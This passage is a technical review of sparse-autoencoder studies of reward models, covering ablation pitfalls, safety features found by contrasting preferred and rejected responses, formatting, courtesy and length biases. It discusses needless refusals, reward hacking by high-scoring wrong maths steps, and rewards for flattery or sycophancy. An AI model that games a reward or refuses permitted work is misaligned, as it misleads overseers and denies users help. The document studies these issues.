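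The general warning still applies to features, because their direct contributions also leave out what the later layers do. Using many prompts, McGrath and colleagues found a similar disagreement between direct and ablation effects in most layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The two measures agreed better in the late layers, as expected, since fewer layers remained to change the effect.

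The correlations themselves don't apply to removing one feature, which is a far smaller edit than replacing an MLP's output at every token and doesn't bring in activations from another text. The results also aren't evidence against attribution patching, because its gradients pass through the later layers that a direct contribution leaves out.

A feature-level comparison would cover several hundred features in one reward model, checking each feature's direct contribution and gradient estimate against the actual effect of ablating it. Riggs and Brinkmann had gradient estimates and ablation effects for 300 features per layer but did not publish a comparison of the two.

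### How ablation can mislead

Actually removing a feature shows what the model does without it, which is not always what the feature does in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues found that when they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before and partly compensated for the change. They call this the Hydra effect, and it occurred even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by randomly disabling parts of a network. A reward model with two ways of detecting an insult could give almost the same score when a researcher removes one of them.

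A dictionary can split one concept across several features. When Riggs and Brinkmann removed their main feature for repeated text, part of the penalty remained. A second feature, which responds to punctuation after repeated text, accounted for some of the rest. Similarly, one feature in a dictionary may correspond to several in another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies image models, therefore looks for the best single match in the second dictionary and also builds a replacement from a weighted sum of its features. The measured effect of "the repetition feature" thus depends on how the dictionary divides the concept.

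Removing a group of related features together partly solves this problem, but the researcher has to run that ablation separately, because adding up the individual effects can give the wrong total. In the politeness example, removing either feature alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the score by one point.

The edited activation may also be unlike any that the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that all lie within a circle of radius R. Combining the first coordinate of (R, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, R) gives (R, R). Each coordinate is within its normal range, but the point lies outside the circle, 1.41R from its centre.

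Setting a sparse feature to zero gives it an ordinary value, since it is inactive on most tokens, but the resulting combination of features can still be unusual. If a feature for apologies and a feature for the word "sorry" are always active together, removing only one leaves a state that no text produces. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates pathways that ordinary text does not. In the pernicious case, the result can appear to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason.

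Rewriting the text avoids this problem because the activations come from real input. This is partly why the hand-written dialogues are a useful check on the ablations. But a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. Deleting an apology also deletes its full stop, and for a feature that responds to exclamation marks, it is unclear whether to delete the mark or replace it with different punctuation. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest listing the features known to affect the score and checking which of them each rewrite adds or removes.

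## Comparing preferred and rejected responses to find safety features

A contrast uses preference labels to find features that are more active on preferred responses than on rejected ones, or the reverse. Unlike ablation, which measures how a feature affects the score, it needs no interventions and only one run of the reward model per response. This makes it a quick way to shortlist features for a topic if preference pairs on that topic are available. *SAFER* applied it to safety, using preference pairs from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. In a typical pair, the prompt is a harmful request, and one response complies while the other refuses.

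### The contrastive score

The reward model reads each prompt together with one of its responses, and the encoder computes every feature's activation at the last token of each sentence. For feature i, h_i⁺ is the sum of these activations over all prompts with their preferred responses, and h_i⁻ is the same sum with the rejected responses. The contrastive score is

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

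where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. The score lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the feature is more active on preferred responses.

Here is an example with a dictionary of four features, for which C works out at 1,000:

| What the feature responds to | h⁺ | h⁻ | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 900 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Insults | 100 | 500 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
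| Numbered lists | 1,100 | 1,090 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| The name of a rare drug | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

Without C, the drug name would rank first based on only a few sentences. Adding C pushes the scores of rare features towards zero. It also favours features with larger total activation, which is why refusals move above insults.

The sums include activations from the prompt's sentences, which are the same whichever response follows. These activations cancel in the numerator but enlarge the denominator, so features that respond mainly to harmful requests score lower. This is helpful because such features cannot explain why one response was preferred over the other.

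The sums also grow with the number of sentences. If preferred responses had twice as many sentences as rejected ones, a feature that was equally active on every sentence could score up to 0.33 even if it were unrelated to safety. *SAFER* corrects for length only later, when it scores individual pairs.

### From 16,384 features to 32

The researchers ranked the features by the size of s_i and had GPT-4o rate the leading ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. They kept only the 32 features rated 5, to filter out those that separate the responses but are unrelated to safety.

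*SAFER* compares these ratings with human ratings on 500 features drawn at random from the dictionary. GPT-4o and the human raters gave the same rating to more than 80% of the features, differed by one or two points on about 15%, and never differed by more than two. In a separate sample of 100 random features, GPT-4o's ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale, so the raters are very unlikely to have agreed this often by chance. However, the method depends on distinguishing a 5 from a 4 among features with a large contrast, and *SAFER* does not report agreement for those features separately.

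The contrast seems to find safety features. GPT-4o's ratings of the 100 features with the largest contrasts clustered near 5, well above those of the random sample.

However, the rating scale doesn't distinguish unsafe content from refusals. Its top rating, 5, is for features strongly related to safety, such as "unsafe content or refusal". A feature for instructions on stealing a car and a feature for declining to give them would both get a 5, so only the sign of s_i would distinguish them.

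### Topic or conduct

Feature 1472 has the highest contrastive score in the dictionary, 0.59, which means that its total activation was at least 3.9 times as high with the preferred responses as with the rejected ones. GPT-4o gave the feature a 5 and described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. If that description were literally true, the responses that people preferred for their safety would contain about four times as much harmful material as the ones they rejected.

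The feature also can't be detecting only a harmful topic. A response that mocks poor people and one that explains why it won't are both about class, so a feature that detected only the topic should be about equally active on both and score near zero. Length is also unlikely to explain the score, since the preferred responses would need about four times as many sentences as the rejected ones.

The most plausible reading is that feature 1472 responds to harmful subjects in text that declines or criticises them. Refusals often name the thing they refuse. Consistent with this, *SAFER* reports that the feature was strongly active on the preferred response in an example about classism. GPT-4o probably found many mentions of discrimination and described that subject, because it wasn't instructed to say whether the text supported or opposed it.

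A few extra texts would test this reading. If the feature is also active on refusals of harmless requests, it detects the wording of refusals. If it is active on an encyclopedia entry about class prejudice, it detects the subject after all.

*SAFER* describes six more of its features in detail, with one description by GPT-4o and one by a person:

| Feature | More active on | GPT-4o's description | Human description |
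|---|---|---|---|
| 5351 | Preferred | Data protection, including refusals to reveal personal data | Personal data, privacy and the laws on them |
| 5999 | Preferred | Avoiding stereotypes, promoting inclusion | Diversity, respect, stereotypes and bias |
| 13679 | Preferred | Refusing guidance on illegal or harmful acts | Refusing illegal, harmful or unethical behavior |
| 8102 | Rejected | Aggressive and disrespectful language | Insults |
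| 11702 | Rejected | Avoiding harm, promoting respect and consent | Avoiding violence, emphasising understanding |
| 12174 | Rejected | Instructions for cybercrime, offensive language | Cybersecurity, malware and data theft |

For features 5351, 5999 and 12174, GPT-4o describes what the text does, while the person mostly describes what it is about. The example pairs for feature 12174 support the person's description. Both responses in each pair go along with a dishonest request, which is about fraud in one pair and rigging an online vote in the other. The feature can't be detecting whether a response complies, because it still separates the two responses strongly, in favour of the preferred response in one pair and the rejected one in the other.

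Feature 11702 is grouped with the unsafe features because its score is negative, although both descriptions say that it responds to text about avoiding harm. In one example, the user asks for tips on backstabbing in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred response gives the tips, and the rejected one refuses because backstabbing is unsafe. The negative score makes sense here because the caution is misplaced. In the other example, the user asks for a story that links offensive traits to a French accent, and the preferred response declines. The feature counts against that response too. It apparently detects cautious language in general, which appears more often in the rejected responses in these datasets than in the preferred ones. Treating the feature as a sign of unsafe behavior therefore penalizes sensible refusals as well as unnecessary ones.

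### Safety features in SARM

SARM offers a useful comparison because each of its features has a weight that fixes its effect on the score. Zhang and colleagues publish six features related to safety:

| Feature | Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 30565 | Instructions for illegal actions | −5.46 |
| 11941 | Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
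| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

All the weights have the signs a designer would want, but this is a weaker test than it looks. SARM's training usually gives a negative weight to any feature that correlates with harmful answers in the training pairs, whatever else the feature responds to.

The labels are again less reliable than the signs. The published contexts for feature 34669, which has a negative weight, are passages that encourage theft or identity fraud and tell the reader to take care not to get caught. From the label alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the feature responds to warnings about the consequences of crime and that SARM penalizes such warnings. The positive feature for ethical considerations is harder to interpret. One of its three published contexts suggests discussing equality and respect instead,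 as a refusal might, but another is only a stock offer to answer further questions, so the feature may partly detect the polite ending of a refusal.

### The retraining test

The main evidence for the 32 features in *SAFER* comes from using them to rank preference pairs. For each response, the researchers add up the activations of the features with positive s_i and subtract those of the features with negative s_i:

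Φ = Σ_positive h_m − Σ_negative h_n

They divide Φ by the number of tokens, n, to correct for length, and compare the two responses:

pair score = Φ⁺/n⁺ − Φ⁻/n⁻

Suppose only the features for refusals and insults from the example above remain after the rating. The preferred response has 50 tokens and a total refusal activation of 12, which gives 12/50 = 0.24. The rejected response has 80 tokens and a total insult activation of 8, which gives −8/80 = −0.10. The pair scores 0.34. A high score means that the preferred response is clearly safer than the rejected one, and a negative score means that it is less safe, at least as measured by these features.

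If the features capture safety, the pairs with the highest scores should be the ones from which a reward model learns about safety. The label-flipping experiments described earlier test this, and the safety and chat parts of RewardBench show which abilities suffer. With 5% of labels reversed, the scores were:

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
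|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| At random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| Largest gap in reward | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| Highest score on the 32 features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

Reversing random labels barely affected safety, so a drop of 20 points is strong evidence that the features found pairs that matter. The chat scores are just as informative. Choosing pairs by the gap between the reward model's own scores damaged chat even more than safety, presumably because a large gap can reflect any difference in quality. The features damaged safety alone. (The slight rise in chat, from 89.39 to 91.34, is probably noise, since random reversals at different rates gave the smaller model chat scores anywhere from 84.08 to 91.90.)

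This selectivity is easy to explain without assuming much about the features. Chat questions seldom call for a refusal, so a model that has learned to misjudge refusals can still judge chat responses well. Any method that reliably finds pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer might have the same selective effect.

The researchers tried one such alternative on the smaller model, ranking the pairs by scores from GPT-4o-mini. With 5% of labels reversed, safety stayed at 91.89 and chat fell to 76.82, so this ranking was far worse. The result is surprising, because GPT-4o-mini can recognise a refusal. *SAFER* doesn't describe the rating scale, but if the ratings were whole numbers, thousands of pairs may have tied for the top places, and the choice among them would have been arbitrary.

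A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" would be a more informative comparison. Dividing by the number of tokens favours short responses in which most sentences are refusals, and a phrase search would find many of the same responses. If the search worked as well as the 32 features, the test would show that refusals are easy to find, but not that the dictionary detects anything subtle.

Removing the lowest-scoring pairs, in the hope that many were mislabeled, had a smaller effect. Removing 4% worked best, raising the safety score by 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. In the main results, feature-based removal beat both random and reward-based removal for both models at all five rates, from 2% to 10%, but its average gain over the full dataset was only about one point. As with the smaller model, *SAFER* gives two different scores for the larger model with 8%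 removed, 95.95 and 94.83.

A low pair score doesn't always mean a bad label, which may be why the gains are small. In one published low-scoring pair, the user asks for help making an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The preferred response explains how and adds a note about the law, while the rejected one refuses, and many people would agree with that label. Removing such pairs takes away examples that teach a reward model not to reward needless refusals. *SAFER* attributes the uneven results at higher rates to the loss of rare boundary cases.

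### Labels are not scores

The formula for s_i uses activations and preference labels but not the reward model's score, so a feature can have a large contrast without affecting the score. For example, the reward model might represent the difference between refusing and complying with several features and use only one to compute the score, but all of them would appear near the top of the list.

The opposite error, missing a feature that affects the score, is more serious for an audit. Suppose a reward model has learned to score flattery higher, although flattery is equally common in the dataset's preferred and rejected responses. The contrast for flattery is then near zero, so the feature is left off the list. Because the contrast finds features that correlate with the labels, positively or negatively, it is badly suited to finding reward-model preferences that the labels don't reflect.

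Testing whether the reward model uses a feature requires an intervention, and *SAFER* includes a small one. The researchers took feature 3389, which responds to refusals and to text that discourages violence and hatred, and multiplied its activation by five. This raised the scores of 20 preferred responses to safety prompts by 1.04 points on average, and those of 20 preferred responses in ordinary chats by 0.02. In one randomly chosen pair, the preferred response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected response's score stayed the same.

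At least this feature affects the score. Multiplying its activation by five adds four times the usual amount, so if the effect is roughly linear, the feature normally contributes about a quarter of a point to the scores of such responses. But the experiment covers only one of the 32 features and has no random feature for comparison, and the average change for rejected responses is not reported. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment for feature 1472. A better test would be to remove all 32 features from the original reward model and measure how much the gap shrinks on safety pairs, which would take little extra effort.

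### The same features without a reward model

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found very similar features without using a reward model. They converted each response into a vector with a general text-embedding model from OpenAI, subtracted one response's vector from the other's, and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, of which about four are active on any pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the property it represents.

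GPT-5 then described each feature from five pairs that strongly activate it, and a smaller model checked the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when the two responses have the same number of words.

One of the seven datasets was PKU-SafeRLHF, which *SAFER* also used. Fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, the largest effect in the dataset. Practical advice on committing or hiding wrongdoing lowered it by 30 points. The method found these features from embeddings of the response text alone, without the prompts. Finding such features inside a reward model is therefore evidence about the dataset, but only weak evidence about how the model computes its score.

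The descriptions are also clearer about behavior than the one for feature 1472. GPT-5 saw both responses to the same prompt and had to name the difference between them, so it could not just name their shared subject. Researchers could label reward-model features the same way.

Movva and colleagues also found that in data from LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and users often chose a toxic answer over a proper refusal. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabeled data. Relabeling raised the model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Performance in other areas did not change significantly.

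Features that have never been inside a reward model can also be used to select response pairs that change what a new reward model learns about safety, with little effect on anything else. The retraining test in *SAFER* therefore shows that its features are good at sorting data, but it can't show that the original reward model relied on them.

The LMArena result also shows how much a contrast depends on whose labels it uses. In Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Even with the same dictionary and reward model, the same refusal feature would have a positive contrast in Anthropic's data and a negative one in LMArena's.

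These 32 features predict which response people prefer less well than a reward model trained on the same data. Across five of the datasets, the features had an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model. The gap was much larger on Anthropic's dialogues, where the features scored 0.587 and the reward model scored 0.789. Movva and colleagues caution that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

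### When the contrast measures something else

A contrast can predict the labels well and still reflect the wrong property. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* documents a clear case in an ordinary language model. The researchers looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad in 2,000 solutions, half with high rewards and half with low ones.

The researchers measured how well the features separated the two groups of texts using the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.005 on all 16,384 features. It was 0.79 on the features that best distinguished the two groups, after a projection that brings similar texts together. That high score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen those features for their ability to separate these same texts.

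They then looked for simpler explanations. A classifier given only the words of the solutions, without the language model's activations, separated good and bad solutions with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Three facts about form reached about 0.70 by themselves, though this figure varied a good deal between parts of the data: the length of the text, whether it closed its reasoning section, and whether it put a final answer in a box. Among the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, so much of what looked like better reasoning was that the solution was finished.

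When the researchers repeated the search with a public Llama Scope dictionary trained on general text, no feature separated the groups well enough to qualify. The features that qualified in the original search came from a dictionary trained on the same texts they were supposed to explain.

*SAFER* is less exposed to some of these problems. It uses about 100,000 pairs instead of 2,000 texts, the two responses in each pair always answer the same prompt, and it tests the retrained models on a separate benchmark. When the experiment was repeated with a general dictionary, the features still found many important safety pairs. But refusals, like finished solutions, have a recognisable form. They tend to open with an apology, name a rule and offer an alternative. A fair control would pair proper refusals with harmful answers that open with the same apology, and check whether the features still distinguish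 the refusals from the harmful answers.

### Contrasts in process reward models

*Causal Reward Adjustment* avoids one of these limits by including the reward model's score in the contrast. It studies process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. A search procedure uses these scores to choose which partial solutions a language model should continue. The search goes wrong when an incorrect step gets a high score.

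The researchers labelled steps as hacked if they were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and put all other steps in a normal group. For each feature, they then computed a t-statistic, the difference between its average activations in the two groups divided by the standard error of that difference:

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀)

Here μ, σ² and n are the mean, variance and number of steps, with subscript 1 for hacked steps and 0 for normal ones. The selected features had t above 4 or below −4.

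Unlike s_i, this measure accounts for how much a feature varies, but in a large sample it can select very small differences. With 5,000 hacked steps and 100,000 normal ones, a difference of about 6% of a standard deviation is enough for a feature to be selected. The normal group also mixes high-scoring correct steps with low-scoring wrong ones, so a selected feature might respond to high-scoring steps of any kind, or to harder problems on which mistakes are common. Comparing the hacked steps separately with each of these two groups would help distinguish these possibilities.

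The researchers next tried to cancel the selected features' influence. They replaced each feature's activation with a series of typical values, ran the rest of the reward model for each value, and averaged the resulting scores, weighting each score by how common its value is. The adjusted score for a step no longer depends on how active the feature was on that step.

Using the adjusted scores improved the search in all 12 combinations of two reward models, three language models and two sets of maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, the harder set, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and left those of normal steps almost unchanged. The same procedure with randomly chosen features barely affected either, so the contrast found features that this reward model uses.

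It is much less clear what those features represent. *Causal Reward Adjustment* suggests style, step length and common phrases as possible causes of undeserved scores, but it does not describe the features it selected. The labels used for the contrast may also contain errors. Two of the further examples of reward hacking in the appendix are correct solutions as printed. According to the commentary on one of them, a minus sign is missing, but the printed solution includes it and arrives at −256, which the commentary itself gives as the right answer.

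The dictionaries are not very sparse either. At layer 16 of one of the reward models, based on Mistral 7B, training reduced the average number of active features only from about 4,100 to 3,600. The residual stream there has 4,096 coordinates, so the dictionary uses nearly as many features to describe a vector as the vector has numbers. Riggs and Brinkmann considered 20 to 100 active features good. With 3,600 active at once, there is little reason to expect each feature to stand for a single concept, so successfully adjusting a few of them does not show which concept the reward model was overrating.

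## Features for style, courtesy, sentiment and length

Riggs and Brinkmann looked for the features whose removal most changed the reward model's score, rather than contrasting preferred and rejected answers. Many of the features they published have little to do with whether an answer is good. Their reward model was built on GPT-J, an open language model from 2021.

### Courtesy and phrasing

The table gives the main results from the hand-written dialogues described earlier. The last column shows how much of the score difference between answers with and without a property disappeared when the researchers removed the features.

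| What the features respond to | Effect on the score | Features removed | How far removal closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | 1 | Partly |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | 2 | Mostly in one dialogue, partly over several questions |
| Web addresses | Lowers it | 5 | Not closed |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | 4 | Completely for 2 of 12 altered answers |
| "You're right", "I stand corrected" | Raises it | 3 | Partly |

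The answer "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature raised the score of every text on which it was active, by 1.23 points in the earlier example, but the answers' scores also differed for other reasons. For instance, answers scored higher with a full stop than without one.

For repeated text, the researchers found the second feature with attribution patching followed by ablation. Its direction is related to the first feature's. Their cosine is 0.14, the fifth highest in the dictionary, while the best match among 32,000 random directions in a space this large would be only about 0.06. With both features removed, three of the four test replies scored about the same.

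Many features contribute to the penalty for web addresses. One responds to the characters "://" after "https", another to the slash after ".com", and their directions are similar. An answer with a made-up address scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris, and it still scored lower after the five strongest of these features were removed.

Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score considerably. The main feature here responds to "No problem" only when it follows "Thank you". The other three respond to the thanks, the word "problem" and the punctuation after "thank you".

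Telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake also raised the score on questions about the capital of France, the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. These features are the closest in the study to a feature for sycophancy. However, the tests used plain factual questions, so they don't show whether the model rewards giving in to a user's false claim.

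The published features are not a fair sample of what the reward model rewards. Riggs and Brinkmann mention many other features that looked like what a designer would want, such as those for correct grammar and staying on topic, but write little about them.

### The debate over these features

One reader of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* called the features very superficial. There is no good reason for a reward model to penalize every web address, since a language model can recall many useful ones. The reader asked whether preference learning is that crude, or whether the dictionary can express only simple features and misses the subtler computations that correct them.

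Riggs mostly blamed the model. GPT-J is weak, the dataset is inconsistent, and the reward model separates preferred from rejected responses poorly. Riggs would be very surprised to find the same problems in the reward model behind ChatGPT. Riggs also faulted the dictionary for splitting web addresses into many features when an ideal dictionary would keep them together.

As evidence of poor separation, Riggs reported that the preferred response scored an average of 1.04 points higher across the whole dataset of about 156,000 pairs, and 1.36 points higher across the roughly 136,000 pairs the model had trained on. These figures imply that the rejected response scored about 1.1 points higher on average across the 20,000 or so unseen pairs. Either the model tends to score the rejected response higher on those pairs, or one of the figures is wrong.

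Another reader looked for the origin of the penalties by counting strings in the training split of Anthropic's dataset. The string "https://" appears only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts are 230 and 165. The data therefore support both penalties, but the one for web addresses much more strongly. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was which response contained the string would fit the counts best with a penalty of ln(940/199) = 1.55 points for a web address and ln(230/165) = 0.33 points for "I don't know".

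The "I don't know" feature lowered one response's score by 1.23 points, almost four times the second figure. But that response is among those the feature affected most, so the average penalty may be much closer to what the labels justify.

Nobody has published an analysis of the pairs in which a penalty favors the wrong response. The reader who counted the strings suggested that the model might judge ordinary responses more sensibly than the hand-written ones. Riggs thought this was the most likely explanation for "Thank you. No problem!" because, as far as Riggs knew (without having checked), assistants in the dataset never say both halves and say something like "My pleasure" only after the user has thanked them.

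Odd prompts still matter because training pushes a chat model towards whatever scores highly, including text that was not in the reward model's training data. A third reader concluded that developers must keep a tuned model's output close to the original model's.

### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate than courtesy because one can delete the markup without changing the words. *SteerRM* used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to generate 1,000 questions, each with an answer in Markdown and a plain-text copy of it. After removing near-duplicates and faulty pairs, the researchers kept 500 pairs, divided equally among code, maths, reasoning and everyday chat.

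For each feature j and pair i, they averaged the feature's activation over the tokens of each version and took the difference:

d_ij = (average on the Markdown version) − (average on the plain version)

A feature's strength, μ_j, is the mean of these differences over the 500 pairs, and σ_j measures how much they vary. After scaling both to run from 0 to 1 across all the layers searched, the researchers ranked the features by

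score_j = μ_j / (σ_j + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two features both have a strength of 0.6 but spreads of 0.2 and 0.6, they score about 3 and 1. The first wins because it responds to formatting in almost every pair, whereas the second may respond very strongly in a few and hardly at all in the rest.

Among the ten layers searched, most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3. This makes sense because a pair of asterisks is visible in the tokens and takes little computation to detect.

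Feature 10175, in layer 3, is typical. It activates most strongly on the double asterisks around bold text, in passages as different as a property advertisement and an introduction to a marketing team. Yet its label, written by GPT-4o-mini, is about sections that highlight key features of items or concepts. Another feature responds to headers and code blocks but has a label about installing software. Both labels describe the kind of text that uses the formatting, so a search of the labels for "Markdown" would have missed both features.

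The ranking says nothing about the score, because it uses only activations. To find out whether the features carry a reward for formatting, the researchers silenced the top ten in each of six reward models and tested the models on RM-Bench. This benchmark has every answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. In the easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal split both answers have the same style, and in the hard split the wrong answer has the more elaborate one. Average accuracy over the six models, in per cent, was:

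| Split | Before | Ten features silenced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1 | 83.0 | −5.1 |
| Normal | 74.1 | 73.1 | −1.0 |
| Hard | 46.2 | 53.5 | +7.3 |

A simple model predicts this pattern. Let q be the correct answer's lead on content and m the bonus the reward model gives for better formatting. The correct answer's total lead is q + m on the easy split, q on the normal split and q − m on the hard split. Reducing m therefore lowers accuracy on the easy split, raises it on the hard split and doesn't change it on the normal split. The loss on easy pairs is a sign of success, because the reward model was relying on formatting to get some of them right.

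The gain is larger than the loss because more of the hard pairs are close. If the leads follow a bell curve, shifting them by a fifth of a standard deviation lowers accuracy by four to five points where it starts at 88%, but raises it by about eight points where it starts at 46%.

Silencing the features narrowed the difference between the easy and hard splits from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of the advantage of an elaborate style remained. Some of the remaining advantage may be a preference for length, since detailed answers are longer than concise ones even without Markdown.

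*SteerRM* also changes more than the ten features, because it replaces the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and so discards the reconstruction error. The model's accuracy when run on the reconstruction with no features silenced would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report it.

When *SteerRM* used only 100 pairs to choose the ten features for Skywork-Reward, six were the same as before, but accuracy on the hard split rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2. That run also included reconstruction, so reconstruction alone is unlikely to explain the larger gain. The result also means that much of the effect depends on a few particular features. *SteerRM* describes the method as stable from 100 pairs upwards, which is true of overall accuracy (70.6 and 71.5) but not of the hard split.

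The method also worked on a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Accuracy rose from 39.1 to 44.8 on the hard split, fell from 87.6 to 83.3 on the easy split, and barely changed on the normal split.

### Transfer to other reward models

If formatting features work the same way in every model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the ten chosen on Skywork-Reward should do as well in another model as that model's own ten. The table compares the two sets:

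| Reward model | Easy: before | Own ten | Skywork's ten | Hard: before | Own ten | Skywork's ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 | 81.1 | 75.9 | 47.5 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| URM | 83.9 | 78.3 | 72.7 | 53.7 | 61.0 | 67.9 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 | 81.3 | 72.4 | 51.0 | 54.4 | 52.3 |
| AllenAI, from the instruct model | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 50.1 | 52.0 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 54.2 | 33.9 | 44.2 | 62.3 |

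Transfer worked best for URM, where accuracy on the easy and hard splits ended up less than five points apart and overall accuracy rose slightly. URM is a fine-tuned version of Skywork-Reward, so it probably uses the features in much the same way. In AllenAI's model, which was trained from the base model, accuracy fell 13.1 points on the easy split and rose 1.3 points on the hard split, which looks more like general damage than the removal of a bias.

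The strangest result is for Tulu 3, where the edit must have removed or distorted something besides the reward for formatting. Accuracy on the hard split rose by 28.4 points, which *SteerRM* presents as evidence of strong transfer, but this put it above accuracy on the easy split. The model had therefore gone from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones, whereas removing a bonus for formatting should only have closed the gap between the two splits. Accuracy on the normal split, where formatting can't help either answer, also fell from 73.8 to 63.4.

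The features may well detect the same markup in all these models, but how each model uses that information depends on its reward training.

### A test with polite wrong answers

The researchers also applied the method to politeness, again on Skywork-Reward. They took 200 pairs of plain-text answers on maths and code, where correctness doesn't depend on tone, and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. This lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Accuracy rose to 66.0% when they silenced features chosen from pairs that differed only in politeness.

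In a set of 200 pairs, these changes amount to a net nine lost and ten regained. The researchers don't report how silencing the features affects the original pairs, so some of the recovery could come from a general improvement unrelated to politeness. They also don't say which features they silenced.

Still, the drop is relevant to Riggs's reply about weak models. Skywork-Reward is much stronger than the model built on GPT-J, yet courtesy still seems to have changed some of its decisions. Paraphrasing an answer without adding anything to it can also reverse a preference, as in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*.

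### Sentiment

No published study appears to have isolated a sentiment feature in a reward model with a value head. In related experiments from 2023, Marks and colleagues instead chose the reward themselves and looked for traces of it in the language model trained on it.

The reward came from VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). For a text s it was

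reward(s) = (1/5) Σ V(token), limited to between −10 and 10

where V is a word's rating. If "happy" has a rating of 4 and "satisfied" a rating of 3, a text with both words and no others on the list earns 1.4 points.

Marks and colleagues trained small language models to continue film reviews in ways that earned a high reward. They picked the layers whose weights had changed most, trained two autoencoders of different sizes on each, and kept the features that appeared in both. GPT-4 then described the features. The researchers added up the absolute ratings of the words in these descriptions as a rough measure of whether the model had learned the reward. Models of all three sizes scored higher after tuning, but the researchers call the measure fairly primitive. It doesn't account for how often a feature is active, and it depends on GPT-4's choice of words.

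A second experiment used a sentiment classifier's output as the reward. As discussed earlier, the model had 13 film-opinion features before tuning and 21 after. The researchers concluded that these counts could not show whether the model had internalised the reward.

In the later paper, Marks and colleagues trained a probe, a simple regression model, to predict the reward from the autoencoders' output. They built sets of three texts that differed in one word, such as "great", "okay" and "awful". The probe's target for the positive word was the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay". Its target for the negative word was minus the distance between the activations for "awful" and "okay". They report that the features the probe relied on were similar to those GPT-4 labelled as relevant to the task.

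These experiments do not examine the inside of a reward model. The reward comes from a word list, which has no activations to decompose, and the decomposed model generates text instead of scoring it. That model can earn more reward by making cheerful words more likely, without representing the reward itself. A language model without this tuning also distinguishes "great" from "awful", so finding that distinction in a tuned model is weak evidence of what the tuning rewarded. Two further tasks used direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

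This set-up has an advantage over studies of reward models trained on human comparisons because the reward formula is known, so a feature's label could be checked against it. For example, the formula ignores grammar, so "not good, not great" earns a positive reward. A model that had learned the formula should favour such phrases, while one that had learned sentiment should avoid them.

### Length

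Length is probably the best-known bias in reward models. Developers found it by reading high-scoring answers and noticing that they were long, without using sparse autoencoders. No study appears to have both found a length feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder dictionary and shown that the reward score depends on that feature.

The nearest attempt is *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *HARVE*. It trains a length feature rather than searching for one. Its autoencoder works on the difference between the final vectors of the two responses in a pair, and reserves one feature for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. Extra loss terms make the length feature follow the difference in word count, and make it rise when someone lengthens a response and fall when someone shortens it.

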